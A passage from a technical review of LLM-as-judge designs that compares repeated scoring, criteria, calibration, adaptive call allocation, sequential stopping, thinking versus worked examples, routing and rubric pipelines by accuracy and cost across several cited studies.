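With the criterion and eight scores, mini reached 81.5% accuracy at 1.2 times the baseline cost. GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with eight scores and no criterion, but at 5.0 times the baseline cost, about four times as much as mini. Under identical prompts, mini was still about two points behind, but a buyer with a fixed budget would compare the models at equal cost. Eight mini scores with the criterion cost about as much as one GPT-5.4 score with the criterion, which was 74.7% accurate. Even two mini scores without the criterion, at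 73.0% and about 0.4 times the baseline cost, were slightly more accurate than a single GPT-5.4 score without it.

These comparisons hold whether the provider charges for the input once or for every score. If each score were billed as a separate request, eight mini scores would cost about 2.1 times the baseline and eight GPT-5.4 scores 8.0 times, so the mini scores would still cost about a quarter as much.

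The most accurate design averaged eight scores from Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, with the criterion included. It reached 85.8% accuracy at a reported 1.3 times the baseline cost. If Haiku uses the same number of input tokens as Sonnet, making eight separate requests would raise the cost to about 2.5 times the baseline, still less than any of the eight-score designs with the larger models.

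The paper describes this result as a gain of 13.5 points over the baseline, but that baseline is the 72.3% from a single score by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model changed along with the method. There is no single-score result for Haiku, and its eight scores without the criterion were already 84.8% accurate. Haiku may just be good at this task with this prompt. The result is useful for choosing a judge, but it doesn't measure what averaging or the criterion contributed.

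The money could also be spent on reasoning. Eight completions cost one reading of the prompt plus eight times the output, so a single call that writes eight times as much would cost the same. Lail and Markham acknowledge that reasoning might replace averaging and that they didn't test it.

### Calibration examples and escalation

Lail and Markham tried two more elaborate techniques, and neither was worth its cost. Calibration shows the judge an already scored answer to another question, to anchor its use of the scale. With GPT-5.4 and one score per answer, the best version raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With eight scores, it reached 81.7% at 5.6 times the baseline cost, while the criterion reached 83.6% at 5.3 times. Combining the criterion with the calibration example and running both GPT-5.4 and mini reached 82.6% at 6.8 times the baseline cost.

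Escalation starts with a small model and calls a larger one when the small model's scores disagree. This disagreement was a weak signal of error. An example the small model judged incorrectly had higher score variance than one it judged correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Escalating individual answers also rarely changed which of the four answers ranked first.

One version used the variance of mini's scores to decide how many GPT-5.4 scores each answer should get, with an average of at most two. It reached 74.9% on about 343 held-out examples, at a reported 1.6 times the baseline cost. Eight mini scores alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. The reported cost also seems to leave out the pilot calls, which were the eight mini scores per answer used to measure variance. Those cost 1.2 times the baseline, and every answer also received at least one GPT-5.4 score,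 which costs 1.0, so the total can't be below 2.2. Two GPT-5.4 scores per answer would cost 1.6, and if the reported figure covers only those scores, the full cost was about 2.8.

Such rules need to be tested on fresh data. Another version, which blended the two models' scores, reached 83.2% on the examples used to tune it but 80.2% on held-out ones, below the 81.5% from averaging eight GPT-5.4 scores.

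### Allocating calls by variance

Uneven spending can still make sense when the judge's scores are stable on some items and erratic on others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of calls among items so as to minimise the largest error in any item's mean score. The standard error of a mean of *n* scores is σ/√*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single score. The largest standard error is smallest when all of them are equal, which requires calls in proportion to variance:

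*n*ᵢ = *B* × σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

Suppose ten calls are split between two items whose scores have variances of 4 and 1. Five calls for each item give standard errors of 0.89 and 0.45. Eight calls for the first item and two for the second give a standard error of 0.71 for both.

In practice the variances are unknown, so the method first scores every item a fixed number of times to estimate them. It then assigns each new call to the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to number of scores. It uses deliberately high estimates so that no item gets too few calls just because its early scores happened to agree.

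Saha and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 answers, two small judge models and four attributes such as helpfulness, drawing each call from 30 stored ratings. For GPT-4.1 nano on helpfulness, the largest error was 0.413 after 50,000 evenly divided calls, 0.291 after 100,000 evenly divided calls, and 0.265 after 50,000 calls allocated by the new method. They describe the saving as about half the calls. The new method at 50,000 calls did better than even division at 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of model and attribute, and worse in the other four.

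These budgets are very large for judging. Fifty thousand calls on 1,000 answers is 50 scores per answer, and the initial estimate alone took about 20, so someone planning eight scores per answer could not complete even that step. The theoretical guarantee requires an even longer initial phase, about 385 scores per answer at these settings, so it doesn't cover the experiment. The length of the phase also depends on a parameter that the researchers tuned on the same experiments. With one poor choice of that parameter, the advantage over dividing calls evenly had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

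An accurate mean can still lead to a wrong verdict, because the method measures each answer's average score under the judge, whether or not the judge is right. It would also score an answer many times if its scores range from 2 to 5, even though a rival that always gets 9 has already beaten it. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues extend the idea to judges with different prices and give more weight to the more consistent ones. This weighting has a similar weakness, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

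Landesberg tried a rule that rescores answers only when the choice between the top two is close. The judge scores all four answers once and stops if the best one leads by at least 10 points out of 100. Otherwise, it rescores the top two until the gap reaches 10 points or each has three scores. In a simulation on the 500-prompt pilot, this rule reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt. Scoring every answer five times reached 51.4% with 20 calls per prompt.

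The rule can use at most eight calls, so with an average of 7.7 it almost never stopped early. The saving came from ignoring the bottom two answers. Landesberg's comparison doesn't include the natural baseline of scoring each of the four answers twice, which also takes eight calls. In Lail and Markham's data, two scores per answer gave two thirds of the gain from five. The adaptive rule may well do better than two scores per answer, but a comparison with 20 calls can't establish that.

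The best allocation of calls also depends on whether the user wants individual verdicts or an average over a benchmark. For an average over *m* items with *k* scores each, the variance is (*b*² + *w*²/*k*)/*m*, where *b*² is the variance between items and *w*² the variance between repeated scores of one item. With a fixed number of calls *B* = *mk*, this equals (*kb*² + *w*²)/*B*, which is smallest at *k* = 1, so scoring new items is better than rescoring old ones if more items are available. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applied a stopping rule based on the precision of the estimates to evaluations with 200 items and ten repeats each. The rule removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. At the upper end, about 60 of 2,000 trials remained, fewer than one per item. Much of the saving may have come from planning more repeats than the evaluations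 needed.

### Sequential stopping and its full cost

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a classical statistical test to decide when a debate should end. After each round, a judge rates from 0 to 1 how much the three debaters agree. The test compares how likely that rating would be in a debate heading for a right answer and in one heading for a wrong answer, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total. The debate stops when the total goes above 2.94 or below −2.94, or after eight rounds. The two thresholds correspond to target error rates of 5%.

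| Task | Measure | Vote over three answers | Five-round debate | Debate with stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GSM8K | Calls per question | 3 | 15 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| MMLU | Calls per question | 3 | 15 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the stopping rule cut the calls by almost three quarters compared with a fixed debate. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, it more than doubled them, because the debaters agreed just as strongly on wrong answers as on right ones and the total hardly changed. Debates on MMLU averaged 7.99 rounds, compared with the 2.38 predicted by a simulation with assumed ratings. On both tasks, a plain vote over three answers used less compute and was at least as accurate, though none of the differences in accuracy were significant.

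The table also excludes the pilot, in which Morandi fitted the rule on 40 labelled questions per task. If each of those debates ran for the full eight rounds, at four calls a round, the pilot took 1,280 calls per task. That adds 6.4 calls to each of the 200 test questions and brings the GSM8K figure to about 10.5. Over 10,000 questions, it would add only 0.13 calls each. The pilot may also have been too small. At about 99% accuracy, we would expect fewer than one of the 40 debates to end in a wrong answer, so the model of a failing debate must have been fitted to very few cases.

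For any design that spends unevenly, the realised cost per item is therefore

pilot cost / number of items judged + mean cost of the remaining calls

Pilot calls whose scores go into the final average, as in Saha and colleagues' method, are already in the budget and should not be counted twice. Calls used only to fit a rule are extra, and so is the work of labelling the pilot items. The same formula applies to routing between thinking and non-thinking judges, and to panels that call additional models only when needed. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), for instance, uses a small labelled set to decide which judges to call. The equal-compute baseline is then an even allocation with the same mean compute, including the pilot.

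Two designs can have the same mean number of calls per item but very different spreads. A design that makes four calls on 90% of items and 44 on the rest averages eight, the same as one that always makes eight, but it needs a much larger reserve and keeps some users waiting far longer. A useful report would give the mean, median, 95th percentile and maximum, along with the share of items that reached the cap. These figures also depend on the mix of easy and hard items, so they need measuring again when the mix changes.

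Billing also affects adaptive methods, because a judge that decides after each score whether to get another must send a new request every time. At Lail and Markham's prices and without caching, each of these requests costs 1.0, while eight scores requested together cost 5.0. Requesting scores one at a time is therefore cheaper than always taking eight only if the judge averages fewer than five scores per answer. The judge could instead request three scores together for 2.1, then five more for 3.3 only when the first three are unclear. This is cheaper than requesting eight at once if fewer than 87% of answers need the second batch. The maximum cost per answer is 5.4, slightly more than for eight at once.

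## Thinking before judging against adding worked examples

Lail and Markham switched off their judges' built-in reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether longer thinking would help a judge more than scoring each answer eight times. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested thinking directly and compared it with several other ways of helping a judge. They used three small open Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can either write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict or skip it. The prompts were the same in both modes, but the sampling settings differed slightly.

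The test was RewardBench, whose pairs of answers fall into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (questions with wrong answers that look good), Safety, and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the 4B model's results, averaged over the four categories.

| Change to the plain prompt | Accuracy | Gain | Operations relative to the plain prompt |
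|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | – | 1.0 |
| Three verdicts combined | 80.0% | +0.9 | 3.0 |
| Three worked examples | 82.2% | +3.1 | 3.7 |
| Five worked examples | 83.3% | +4.2 | 5.8 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | +4.5 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | +4.9 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | +6.2 | 1.4 |
| Thinking switched on | 89.7% | +10.5 | 1.8 |

Each worked example was a question with two answers and the correct verdict. Adding seven examples improved accuracy less than half as much as thinking did and took 4.5 times as many operations. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that thinking is both more accurate and more efficient. The accuracy claim holds up well on average, but the efficiency claim depends on measuring efficiency in operations.

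### Counting reading and writing in operations

Jayarao and colleagues estimated the operations from the number of tokens and the shape of the model. Let *L* be the number of input tokens, *T* the number of output tokens and *N* the number of layers in the model. Inside the model, a list of *d* numbers represents each token, and each layer temporarily widens that list by a factor of *r*. Then

reading = *N* × [(4 + 2*r*) × *L* × *d*² + 2*d* × *L*²]

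writing = *N* × [(4 + 2*r*) × *T* × *d*² + 2*d* × (*L* × *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2)]

The first term in each bracket is the compute needed to pass every token through the model's weights, which is the same per token for reading and writing. The second term is the compute for attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another. For reading, this term grows with the square of the prompt's length. The formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so its totals are about half those given by the usual rule of two operations per parameter, but the ratios between designs are the same.

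Commercial providers charge more for output than for input and discount cached text. Counting operations therefore understates the relative price of methods that generate a lot of output, such as thinking, and overstates that of methods that add a lot of input, such as worked examples.

### The Safety results in operations and in dollars

On the 740 Safety pairs, the 4B model scored 91.7% with seven examples and 87.7% with thinking. If the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.9 to 7.1 points, so the lead is probably real. Examples also beat thinking on Safety with both smaller models, by 8 to 10 points.

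In operations, that extra accuracy looks expensive. The published counts, in trillions, are:

| Design | Reading | Writing | Total relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.90 | 0.683 | 1.0 |
| Seven examples | 26.4 | 0.938 | 7.6 |
| Thinking | 2.88 | 2.48 | 1.5 |
| Rubric | 3.71 | 0.813 | 1.3 |

The price conversion below is calculated from these counts and does not appear in the paper. It assumes that operations are proportional to tokens, that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and that the provider caches the seven examples and charges a tenth of the input price for them. The two price ratios are those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, excluding its storage fee.

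1. The plain prompt costs 2.90 + 5 × 0.683 = 6.32 units.
2. Thinking costs 2.88 + 5 × 2.48 = 15.28 units, or 2.4 times the plain prompt.
3. The examples account for 26.4 − 2.90 = 23.5 units of reading, which caching reduces to 2.35.
4. The prompt with examples therefore costs 2.35 + 2.90 + 5 × 0.938 = 9.94 units, or 1.6 times the plain prompt.

Adding examples is four points more accurate than thinking but uses five times as many operations, so a buyer who counts operations would have to decide whether the accuracy justifies the extra compute. In dollars, adding examples is both cheaper and more accurate, so there is no trade-off. The next table repeats the calculation under other accounting rules.

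| Unit of cost, plain prompt = 1 | Seven examples | Thinking | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Price without caching | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Price with caching at a tenth | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Price with caching at a twentieth | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Operations for writing only | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Caching makes the worked examples cheaper than thinking. Without it, they would be cheaper only if output cost more than about 15 times as much as input. When output costs five times as much as input, the examples are cheaper if cached text costs less than about a third of the normal input rate. GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 charge a twentieth of the normal rate, well below that limit.

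The true advantage of the examples is probably somewhat larger. Because of the attention term, tokens in a long prompt, and those the model writes after it, each take more operations than they would with a short prompt. Assuming that operations are proportional to tokens therefore overstates the bill for the examples. On the other hand, caching requires the same examples in every call. Their length differed by category, which suggests that Jayarao and colleagues chose them by category, so a service handling mixed questions would need several cached blocks and a way to pick between them. The price ratios also come from large commercial models, and a provider hosting small open models might charge differently.

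Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can save operations as well as money by keeping the processed examples in memory. The server then only has to process each new question and its answers, and compute the attention that links them to the examples. Not counting that attention, the Safety prompt with seven examples would take about 1.1 times as many operations as the plain prompt. The published figure of 7.6 times applies to a server that reprocesses the examples for every question.

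Averaged over all four categories at the same prices, with cached input billed at a tenth of the normal rate, a prompt with seven examples costs 1.6 times as much as the plain prompt, and thinking costs 3.2 times as much. Thinking improves accuracy by more than twice as much as the examples do, so neither method is better on both cost and accuracy. A buyer with twice the plain prompt's budget could afford the examples but not thinking on every item.

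The rubric scored 95.3% on Safety, higher than both designs, and used less compute than either by every measure in the table. Part of that score comes from information that an ordinary judge wouldn't have. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests opens with "the correct behavior is to refuse". Deciding whether a request deserves a refusal is often the hard part of judging safety, and choosing the rubric by subset gave the judge that answer in advance. Lail and Markham's criterion sentences also depended on the benchmark's domain label, but those labels revealed much less about the right verdict. Jayarao and colleagues also describe rubrics as the best choice for Safety at every model size, but with the 0.6B model the rubric scored 44.0%, below the plain prompt's 47.8% and well below the 58.0% with seven examples.

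### Missing and misleading costs

The reference answers seem to add little compute because the operation counts cover only the judge. They include the operations for reading each reference but apparently not those Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write it. On Safety, at the prices above and without caching, a prompt with a reference costs 1.1 times as much as the plain prompt. If Claude's price per token were the same as the 4B judge's, writing the reference would raise that to 1.8 times, or to 1.5 if one reference served both answer orders. Claude would actually have cost much more. The 6.2-point gain also draws on knowledge from a stronger model, and a buyer who can pay for that model could ask it for the verdict instead.

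The operation totals also can't be used to compare models, for example to tell whether a small model that thinks uses less compute than a larger one that doesn't. The total for reading the plain Safety prompt is given as 2.90 trillion for all three models, and the other categories show the same pattern. That can't be right, because both *N* and *d* in the formula depend on the model, and the largest has more than six times as many parameters as the smallest. The ratios between designs on one model should still be roughly correct.

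With thinking on, the 1.7B model averaged 77.9% accuracy, close to the 4B model's 79.1% with the plain prompt. Taken at face value, the published totals imply that the thinking 1.7B model uses about 1.8 times as much compute as the 4B model. Scaling the totals by the number of parameters lowers that ratio to about 0.8, so the smaller model would use slightly less compute.

The accounting also overstates the compute used by repeated sampling. Jayarao and colleagues count three verdicts as three times the compute of one, which assumes that the model processes the prompt again for each. If it processes the prompt once and generates three verdicts, it uses about 1.4 times as many operations as the plain prompt.

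This correction makes it easy to find the equal-budget baseline for thinking. Both designs use the same prompt and differ only in their output, so the number of plain verdicts that fit the budget of one verdict with thinking is the number of output tokens with thinking divided by the number without it. This ratio is the same whether the budget is measured in operations or dollars.

| Category, 4B model | Plain prompt | Three verdicts | Thinking | Plain verdicts at the cost of thinking | Price of thinking relative to the plain prompt |
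|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.7% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 96.1% | 7.3 | 4.8 |

On Chat, combining three verdicts did exactly as well as thinking and used less compute. On Chat Hard and Reasoning, the first two extra verdicts added less than two points, so it is very unlikely that another two to four would add the remaining 17 or 18 needed to match thinking. On these two, thinking clearly matters more than the amount of compute. On Safety, the plain judge performed about one operation of writing for every four of reading, so thinking beat a judge that already wrote a short explanation rather than just a letter.

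The compute used when thinking varies with the model as well as the category. The paper's text gives a range of 1.3 to 2.9 times the plain prompt's operations, but its results include a figure of 4.3 times for the 0.6B model on Reasoning. When thinking, that model also gave no readable verdict on 14% of Reasoning items, compared with 7% under the plain prompt. The 4B model rarely gave unreadable verdicts except with the rubric on Reasoning, where 3.4% were unreadable.

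### Where thinking pays

Thinking helped most on comparisons that required reasoning. The 4B model gained 19 points on Reasoning and nearly as many on Chat Hard, but only 1.0 on Chat and 3.5 on Safety. The two smaller models gained almost nothing on Safety. Across 23 other languages, thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy by 20 points on Reasoning and did not change it on Chat.

Thinking also made verdicts more stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the 4B model kept the same verdict on 91% of pairs with thinking and 83% without. The judges sampled their outputs at random, so they might have changed some verdicts even with the order fixed.

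In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of tests. They ran Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Overall, the gains from thinking were substantial but expensive. They were largest relative to their cost in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, thinking helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy.

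| Model | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Tokens relative to no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 |

Thinking with the same 4B model thus multiplies the measured compute by 6.3 in Zhang and colleagues' paper and by 1.8 in Jayarao and colleagues'. The ratios differ mostly because Zhang and colleagues count only the tokens that the judge generates, while Jayarao and colleagues also count reading the prompt, which is the same with or without thinking and so lowers the ratio. Counting only generation in Jayarao and colleagues' results gives an average ratio of about 4.9.

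The prompts also differed slightly. Zhang and colleagues asked the non-thinking judge for "a short explanation" and the thinking judge for "an explanation". The word "short" may have reduced the non-thinking judge's output and widened the gap in compute between the two. Its effect on accuracy is unknown.

Their case studies suggest why the benefit of thinking varies. One JudgeBench pair asked how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is eight, because there are seven multiples of 7 in that range and 49 contributes a second factor. Without thinking, the judge preferred the answer with the fuller explanation, although that answer had miscounted the factors from 49. With thinking, the judge worked out the count and chose the right answer. Another pair asked why Mars looks red, and one answer blamed copper oxide instead of iron oxide. The judge spotted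 the error in both modes, so the extra tokens didn't improve its judgment. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge chose correctly without thinking but wrongly with it, because it concentrated on a side issue.

Reasoning before judging does not always help on mathematics, however. Laddha and colleagues had 13 small judges decide whether solutions were correct, once with a one-word verdict and once with step-by-step reasoning. On mathematics, the one-word verdict was more accurate for eight of them. Reasoning lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 97.7% to 91.6% on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the GSM8K word problems, but raised it from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

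This is probably because the prompt gave these judges the reference answer. Checking a mathematics solution then only requires comparing two final numbers, which takes no reasoning. A judge that reasons anyway can follow the solution's plausible steps to a false conclusion. In the other two experiments, the judge had to work out which answer was right without a reference. Whether thinking helps in mathematics therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt includes the answer.

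### Routing items between the two modes

If thinking helps on only some items, a judge could save money by thinking only on those. In Jayarao and colleagues' overlap figures, thinking was right and the plain prompt wrong for only 2.7% of cases on Chat, 6.2% on Safety, 16.6% on Reasoning and 22.5% on Chat Hard. A perfect selector would switch thinking on for about 12% of cases on average. It would be two to four points more accurate than constant thinking because it would also avoid thinking on cases where it turns a correct judgment into a wrong one. Some of these disagreements are random, so no real selector could reach that level.

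The overlap figures for Reasoning imply 81.6% accuracy without thinking, but the main results give 77.1%. Using the higher figure would reduce the gain from 19 points to 15. A different weighting of mathematics and code could explain the difference.

RACER, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, learns this selection from examples. It works in four steps:

1. Run the judge in both modes on about 40,000 pairs with known verdicts, and record whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.
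2. Convert the question and the two answers into lists of numbers with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Train a small neural network to turn those numbers into a probability of using thinking.
4. During training, maximise accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget *C*, where one non-thinking verdict costs 1.

The budget works through a price on tokens, λ. Leaving out the terms that smooth the training, the network learns to switch thinking on when

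expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

If λ is 0.02 and thinking uses five extra units of compute, thinking has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. Training raises λ when average compute is over the budget and lowers it when average compute is under the budget.

Such a rule can fail when the questions change. In Zhang and colleagues' data, thinking used 3.4 times as many tokens as not thinking on one training set and 4.7 times as many on the test set. A router that thinks on 42% of items would use 2.0 times the no-thinking tokens on the first and about 2.5 times on the second, breaking a budget of 2. RACER guards against this by training on a pessimistic version of its data. When it estimates token use, it gives more weight to items that use more tokens, in proportion to exp((*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)/τ), where *c*ᵢ is the token use of item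 *i*, *c̄* is the average and a smaller τ means more caution. When it estimates accuracy, it gives more weight to items that the router gets wrong. In the test with a budget of 2, the cautious version stayed within budget but was less accurate than the version without protection against higher token use. Zhang and colleagues switched that protection off for the main benchmarks.

A router should be compared with a baseline that uses the same compute but thinks on a random share of items. This baseline's accuracy lies on the straight line between never thinking and always thinking. The table uses a Llama 3.1 8B judge paired with a reasoning model built on the same base, and the random rows are interpolated from the two endpoints.

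| Design | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never thinking | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Random items, same cost as RACER | 71.6% | 2.05 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| Random items, same cost as RACER | 75.0% | 2.89 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Always thinking | 79.9% | 4.12 |

RACER came within a point of constant thinking with half the compute, and with a larger budget it did slightly better. Its lead over other routers was much smaller. On the three judge benchmarks with Qwen3 4B and a budget of 4, RACER reached 85.8% and an older router, RouteLLM, reached 84.7%, and both used 3.4 of the budget. Two other routers scored 84.1% and 84.3% but used only 2.5 and 2.7, so comparing them with RACER at the same budget doesn't compare them at equal compute.

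The compute figures include only the judge's tokens. In the main experiments, an embedding model with 4 billion parameters also reads every question and both answers before the router decides. Jayarao and colleagues' counts suggest that reading the input takes about 80% of the operations in a plain verdict from a 4B judge, so the router could add up to 0.8 of a plain verdict to every item, or nearly two plain verdicts with the 1.7B judge. The training data also required judging 40,000 pairs both with and without thinking. Because thinking uses about six times as many tokens, this took as many tokens as some 290,000 plain verdicts. That adds the equivalent of 29 plain verdicts per item to a job of 10,000 items, but only 0.3 per item to a job of a million.

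A simpler way to route items is to ask the judge whether it needs to think. Zhang and colleagues tried this, but the models said yes on more than 99% of items, so it saved almost no compute over always thinking. Measuring uncertainty outside the judge seems to work better. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* starts with a reward model, which is trained to output a score directly, and sends only the uncertain pairs to an expensive reasoning judge. This clearly beat sending randomly selected pairs at the same cost. *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* routes between different evaluators and finds that some suit structured reasoning, while others are cheaper or better for creative writing and roleplay.

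### Output caps and token budgets

It is unfair to models that think to put the same cap on every design's output, although this is the simplest way to equalize budgets. Laddha and colleagues' experiment shows why. They used caps of 10 and 8,192 tokens, and three of their 16 judges always think before answering. A ten-token cap cuts these three off in the opening words of their reasoning, before they reach a verdict. Laddha and colleagues therefore tested them only at the higher cap, where one of them, Phi-4-Reasoning, was right 88.2% of the time. Phi-4, a closely related model that doesn't think, scored 89.6% with ten tokens. With the same ten-token cap, Phi-4-Reasoning would have failed for a reason unrelated to its ability to judge.

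How much harm a token cap does depends on where the verdict appears in the output. The 128-token cap in the claim-splitting experiment did no harm because the verdict came first. A thinking judge gives its verdict last, so a cap that is even slightly too low cuts the verdict off.

A model that is told its budget, by contrast, can plan its output to fit. *R2-Router*, a general method for choosing between models, controls answer length by telling the model how many words to use. Judges could receive the same kind of instruction, or a lower reasoning-effort setting where the provider offers one, though neither guarantees a particular length.

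The two conditions in Laddha and colleagues' experiment differed in instructions as well as length. The short-verdict prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the other prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the advantage of short verdicts in mathematics may come from the instruction to look only at the final answer, which a judge could follow at any length cap.

Token caps also distort estimates of savings. Laddha and colleagues describe short verdicts as almost 800 times cheaper, which is roughly 8,192 divided by 10. That figure assumes every reasoned verdict uses all 8,192 tokens and that reading the prompt costs almost nothing. Suppose the question, reference and solution take up 600 tokens and output costs five times as much as input. A ten-token verdict then costs as much as 650 input tokens, including the prompt. A verdict that used all 8,192 tokens would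 cost as much as 41,560 input tokens, about 64 times as much. If the judge stopped after 800 tokens, the short verdict would be about seven times cheaper.

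## Grading pipelines and prompt search against a plain rubric

Thinking and worked examples each change one part of a judge. Other designs rebuild the grading process, for instance by having a model rewrite the rubric, splitting the work into stages or searching automatically for a better prompt. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, published by RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared four such designs with a plain rubric. They studied judges that score one answer at a time, which they call autograders.

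### Five ways to apply a scoring guide

| Method | Preparation | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | None | One call with the benchmark's own scoring guide |
| Metaprompting | A model rewrites the guide, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples | One call with the longer guide |
| List of items | None | One yes-or-no call per required element, then a sum |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the guide into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimiser sets their weights | A weighted sum of the subcriteria scores |
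| Prompt optimisation | Software called DSPy tries variants of the prompt and keeps those with the lowest error | The winning prompt, with worked examples |

Experts had already graded the answers in all four benchmarks:

- PERSUADE has 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 for a refusal to 3 for full compliance.
- BioTAQ has 48 long answers about specialised biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items.
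- TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence, scored from 0 to 6.

The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), all at temperature zero. Error is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so a 10% error on TwistDNA is an average gap of 0.6 points. The table shows the published errors averaged over the five judges.

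| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 12.9% | 13.5% | – | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| HarmBench | 11.9% | 45.4% | – | 25.7% | 20.5% |
| BioTAQ | 16.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | – | 21.5% |
| TwistDNA | 5.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | – | 19.0% |

When each judge is counted separately, the single rubric had lower error than a more elaborate method in 52 of 60 comparisons. Many of the differences were small, but the rubric beat criteria decomposition in all ten comparisons and prompt optimisation in 19 of 20.

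The study's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares the five judges with two weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and Prometheus (an open model fine-tuned for grading) on HarmBench. The weaker judges also used the single rubric, so the reduction comes from changing the model, not the method. The table above compares the methods using the same model.

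Some of the worst results look more like malfunctions than poor judgment. With prompt optimisation, four of the five judges had the same error on TwistDNA, 18.8%. With metaprompting, four had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on HarmBench. Different models rarely have the same error unless they all give nearly every answer the same score or the software replaces unreadable outputs with a default. Dev and colleagues instead blame overly detailed rubrics and overfitting. The distribution of scores would help settle which explanation is right. On PERSUADE, where no such malfunction seems to have occurred, metaprompting was only 0.6 points worse than the original guide.

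### Costs, and the one method that needed matching

The study reports costs only for the single rubric. GPT-4.1 graded the 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19 and the 48 biology answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16. Non-expert staff paid $60 an hour cost $300 for the essays and $240 for the biology answers. They made slightly larger errors than GPT-4.1, though only three people took part in each test. At crowd-worker rates, the human cost would fall to about $80 for the essays and $64 for the biology answers.

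Knowing how much compute the other methods use would mostly not change the verdict. Criteria decomposition, metaprompting and prompt optimisation all add preparation and usually lengthen the prompt. A method that uses more compute and grades worse than a plain rubric is the worse choice even without matching compute, as claim-splitting was on questions where completeness mattered.

Unlike the other methods, the list of items sometimes beat the single rubric. On BioTAQ it lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues say that such differences may be chance, but the 95% confidence interval for this one is roughly 3 to 18 points, even if the two sets of errors are treated as independent. The two smaller GPT models also improved, but by less. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o the single rubric was slightly better, perhaps because larger models can keep track of many criteria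 at once.

Haiku's gain required a separate call for each item on the list, and each call had to include the answer again. The study did not test a baseline with the same compute, which would run Haiku several times with the single rubric. Changing the model would have been simpler, since one call to GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 15.2%, about the same as Haiku with a series of calls, and one call to GPT-4.1 had an error of 12.0%.

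### Grading competition mathematics

Mathematical proofs seem a more promising case for pipelines, because a grader has to follow a long argument and one early mistake can invalidate the rest. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) tested pipelines on two sets of human-graded competition solutions. The pipelines included G-Eval, Chain-of-Verification and debate, which had already done poorly against voting on reasoning problems. In G-Eval, the judge writes its own evaluation steps and then follows them. In Chain-of-Verification, it drafts a verdict, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the verdict.

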